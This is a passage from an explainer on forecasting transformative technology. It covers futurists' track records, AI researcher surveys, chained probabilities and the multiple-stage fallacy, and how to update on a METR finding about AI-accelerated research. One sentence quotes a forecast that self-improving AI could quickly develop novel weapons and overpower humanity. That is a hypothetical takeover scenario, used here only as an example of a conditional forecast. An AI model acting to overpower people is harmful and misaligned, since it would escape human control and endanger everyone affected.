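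Forecasts based only on a trend are also hard to check in advance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and proposed a law of acceleration for human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no machine in mind, so an engineer could not have checked any part of his prediction before 2025, whereas Tsiolkovsky's critics could check his arithmetic in 1903. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version of the trend argument, in which each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over.

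### How accurate have futurists been?

Denain and Ho think the track record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad". Published attempts to score it disagree. Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to check old predictions by the science fiction writers Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that Arb could clearly judge, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky titled his 2022 essay on the results *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

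Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu scored a different group in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He found that most of the well-known futurists he examined, including Kurzweil, were right about 10% of the time or less. Those who did better usually knew the relevant field in depth, while the others relied on general stories about progress.

The two studies disagree partly because they scored different people and differed in how strictly they scored them. The percentages also mean little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Being right half the time would be poor for predictions that most people already believed, but excellent for ones that almost everyone rejected. Neither study tested exploratory engineering specifically. Luu's finding about expertise gives some support to Denain and Ho's procedure, which relies on detailed knowledge of one technology,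 but the low scores he gave are a good reason to distrust broad forecasts about society as a whole.

### What AI researchers expect

In its 2023 survey, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning AI that can, without help, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely the pace of global technological improvement would be to increase dramatically, for example tenfold, once such AI existed. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the question.

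About 300 people answered, and the median answer was a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same medians for 2016 and 2022. If the chance were the same every year, 20% in two years would imply more than 96% in thirty. The lower figure of 80% suggests that respondents expect explosive progress either to start fairly soon or to meet obstacles that could last for decades.

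They were less confident about superintelligence, giving a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans after two years and 60% after thirty. Many respondents may therefore think that large numbers of near-human-level AIs would be enough to speed up progress tenfold, as in the lower-bound argument.

However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that in such surveys the wording of a question can change the answers, the people who reply may not be typical, and respondents may stay close to the first number they think of. Wording had a large effect in the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, introduced in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, researchers gave 2098, according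 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Thirty years after those dates is 2072 or 2128, so the choice of wording decides whether the 80% chance falls within this century.

Portfolio also reports that only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. For forecasts about megastructures and medicine, it matters more that all the respondents study AI. Their answers are useful evidence about the potency assumption, but the respondents have no special knowledge of smelting on Mercury or of how cells age.

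### Five steps at 80%

Fisher and Severini call people "strong" transformationalists if they believe technology will inevitably transform humanity, and "weak" ones if they think it likely. They count Bostrom as weak because his forecast depends on two conditions, that technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. A strong transformationalist has to give every condition a probability close to 100%, which is very hard to justify for a forecast with several parts.

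The claim that superintelligence could soon build a Dyson swarm has five parts, covering physics, discovery, resources, speed and choice. Suppose that each part has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

So a forecaster who is fairly confident at every step should still bet two to one against the swarm.

The multiplication is correct only if each 80% already takes the earlier successes into account. People often estimate each step on its own and then multiply, which gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a light, simple collector design exists. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of succeeding, because a simple design is easier to discover, needs less material, takes less time to build and is more attractive to governments. If it doesn't, each step has a 45%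 chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but success at one step is evidence that a simple design exists.

| Step | Separate causes | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows it | 80% | 80% |
| Someone discovers how | 80% | 87% |
| Resources suffice | 80% | 91% |
| It happens quickly | 80% | 93% |
| Someone chooses to do it | 80% | 94% |
| **All five** | **33%** | **55%** |

If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all of them succeed would be 80%. If success at some steps made success at others less likely, the chance could be far below 33%. For example, a superintelligence that spread very fast might frighten governments into banning large projects in space.

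Long chains can also make almost any claim look unlikely. Splitting the same five steps into ten and giving each 80% lowers the result to 11%, and splitting them into twenty lowers it to about 1%, although nothing about the swarm has changed. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% per stage, Trump's chance was about 2%. Trump won. One result can't prove that a probability was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because a candidate who had survived the first three was stronger than he had looked at the start.

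People are reluctant to give a step a 98% chance even when that is warranted, and the error grows with each extra step. They also forget alternative routes. If there were three independent ways to build a swarm, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 70%. An enthusiast can misuse this reasoning by listing many routes that would all fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of chips in space.

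A forecaster can guard against both tricks by estimating the whole claim directly, then again after splitting it into five steps, and again after splitting it into ten. If the answers differ widely, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

### Writing a forecast that others can use

A useful forecast states its assumption in enough detail for someone to disagree with it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that if AI goes through a feedback loop of self-improvement, she expects the resulting systems to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower humanity in a conflict. This is a proper conditional forecast because it states the condition first. But "very quickly" could mean a week or three years, and the statement doesn't mention what factories the AIs would control. A forecaster using it would need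 to specify both the timescale and the factories.

Readers also need the forecast for the case in which the assumption is false. Suppose two forecasters agree that world power use has a 40% chance of growing tenfold by 2060 if the potency and achievability assumptions hold, and a 1% chance if they don't. One gives the assumptions a 10% chance of being true, and the other gives them 60%. Their overall forecasts are then

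- 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%
- 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 1% = 24.4%

If they published only the totals, they would seem to disagree about energy, when in fact they disagree only about the assumptions.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*, and found that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do, so persuading either of them about the economics would do little to close the gap.

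A forecaster should estimate the chance that a technology is possible separately from the date it would arrive. The forecast "a Dyson swarm in 2150" could come from someone who is certain that a swarm will work and thinks it will take a century, or from someone who gives it a one-in-three chance of ever existing. The first should change the date after a ten-year delay, while the second should mainly respond to evidence about whether machines in space can copy themselves.

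A forecaster should also give a range of dates, which is more useful for planning than a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two dates with their probabilities instead of one median year. For the automation of all tasks or occupations, it suggests summarizing the forecasts as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Finally, a forecaster should say in advance what would change the estimate. The best observations are those for which people on each side expect different results.

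| Question | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace experiments? | It correctly predicts the results of hundreds of trials of new kinds of drug | Its predictions keep failing for drugs unlike those in its data |
| Can industry grow without workers? | Factories double their output within a year with no new staff | Each new factory needs as many skilled people as the last |
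| Can machines copy themselves in space? | A machine on the Moon makes most of its own parts from local rock | Tests keep failing because the same few parts have to come from Earth |
| Can medicine halt ageing? | A biomarker correctly predicts deaths in several trials | Drugs improve the biomarker but not survival |

On 5 November 2026, METR released findings from four of its researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that the company's AI development, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The company redacted the most important evidence, citing the risk of helping competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the data.

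Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance that AI research will sustain its own acceleration. If METR's finding is three times as likely when that view is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to 56%. If the redactions and the narrow tests make the finding only one and a half times as likely, it should rise to 39%. The forecaster should therefore raise the probability of the potency assumption, by an amount that depends on how much they trust data that few people have seen. The estimated doubling time of a robot factory should hardly change. Cotra said that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

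### Neither all-powerful nor stuck in the present

A useful test of a forecast is to ask what difficult but possible things a superintelligence could not do by a given date. Someone who can't name any isn't making a forecast. Some people answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way, but that reply fits a Dyson swarm in forty years, a swarm in a week and a perpetual motion machine equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

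The reply is partly right, because a superintelligence could find routes that no person has thought of. A forecaster can assign this a probability. If the known route to a swarm has a 33% chance of success, and unknown routes have an independent 10% chance, the total chance is about 40%. Someone who wants to raise the total to 95% has to explain why unknown routes are so likely to exist and to be fast.

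The opposite error is to treat today's failures as permanent. In January 1920, seventeen years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, *The New York Times* mocked the engineer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum. It printed a correction in July 1969, while three astronauts were on their way to the Moon. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and a reactor was working nine years later. Famous mistakes like these are also a biased sample, because people rarely collect quotations from those who correctly said an invention would fail.

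A forecaster can judge an assumption better by asking what kind of obstacle is in the way. More intelligence can't help collectors capture more light than the Sun emits. It can reduce the number of experiments needed to find missing facts, though probably not to zero. High prices, clumsy robots and low success rates are the weakest grounds for calling something impossible. A forecaster who treated the failed diamond experiments as a limit on mechanosynthesis in 2023 would have been badly wrong by 2026. That progress doesn't justify assuming a working nanofactory by 2030, because many more steps still have to succeed.
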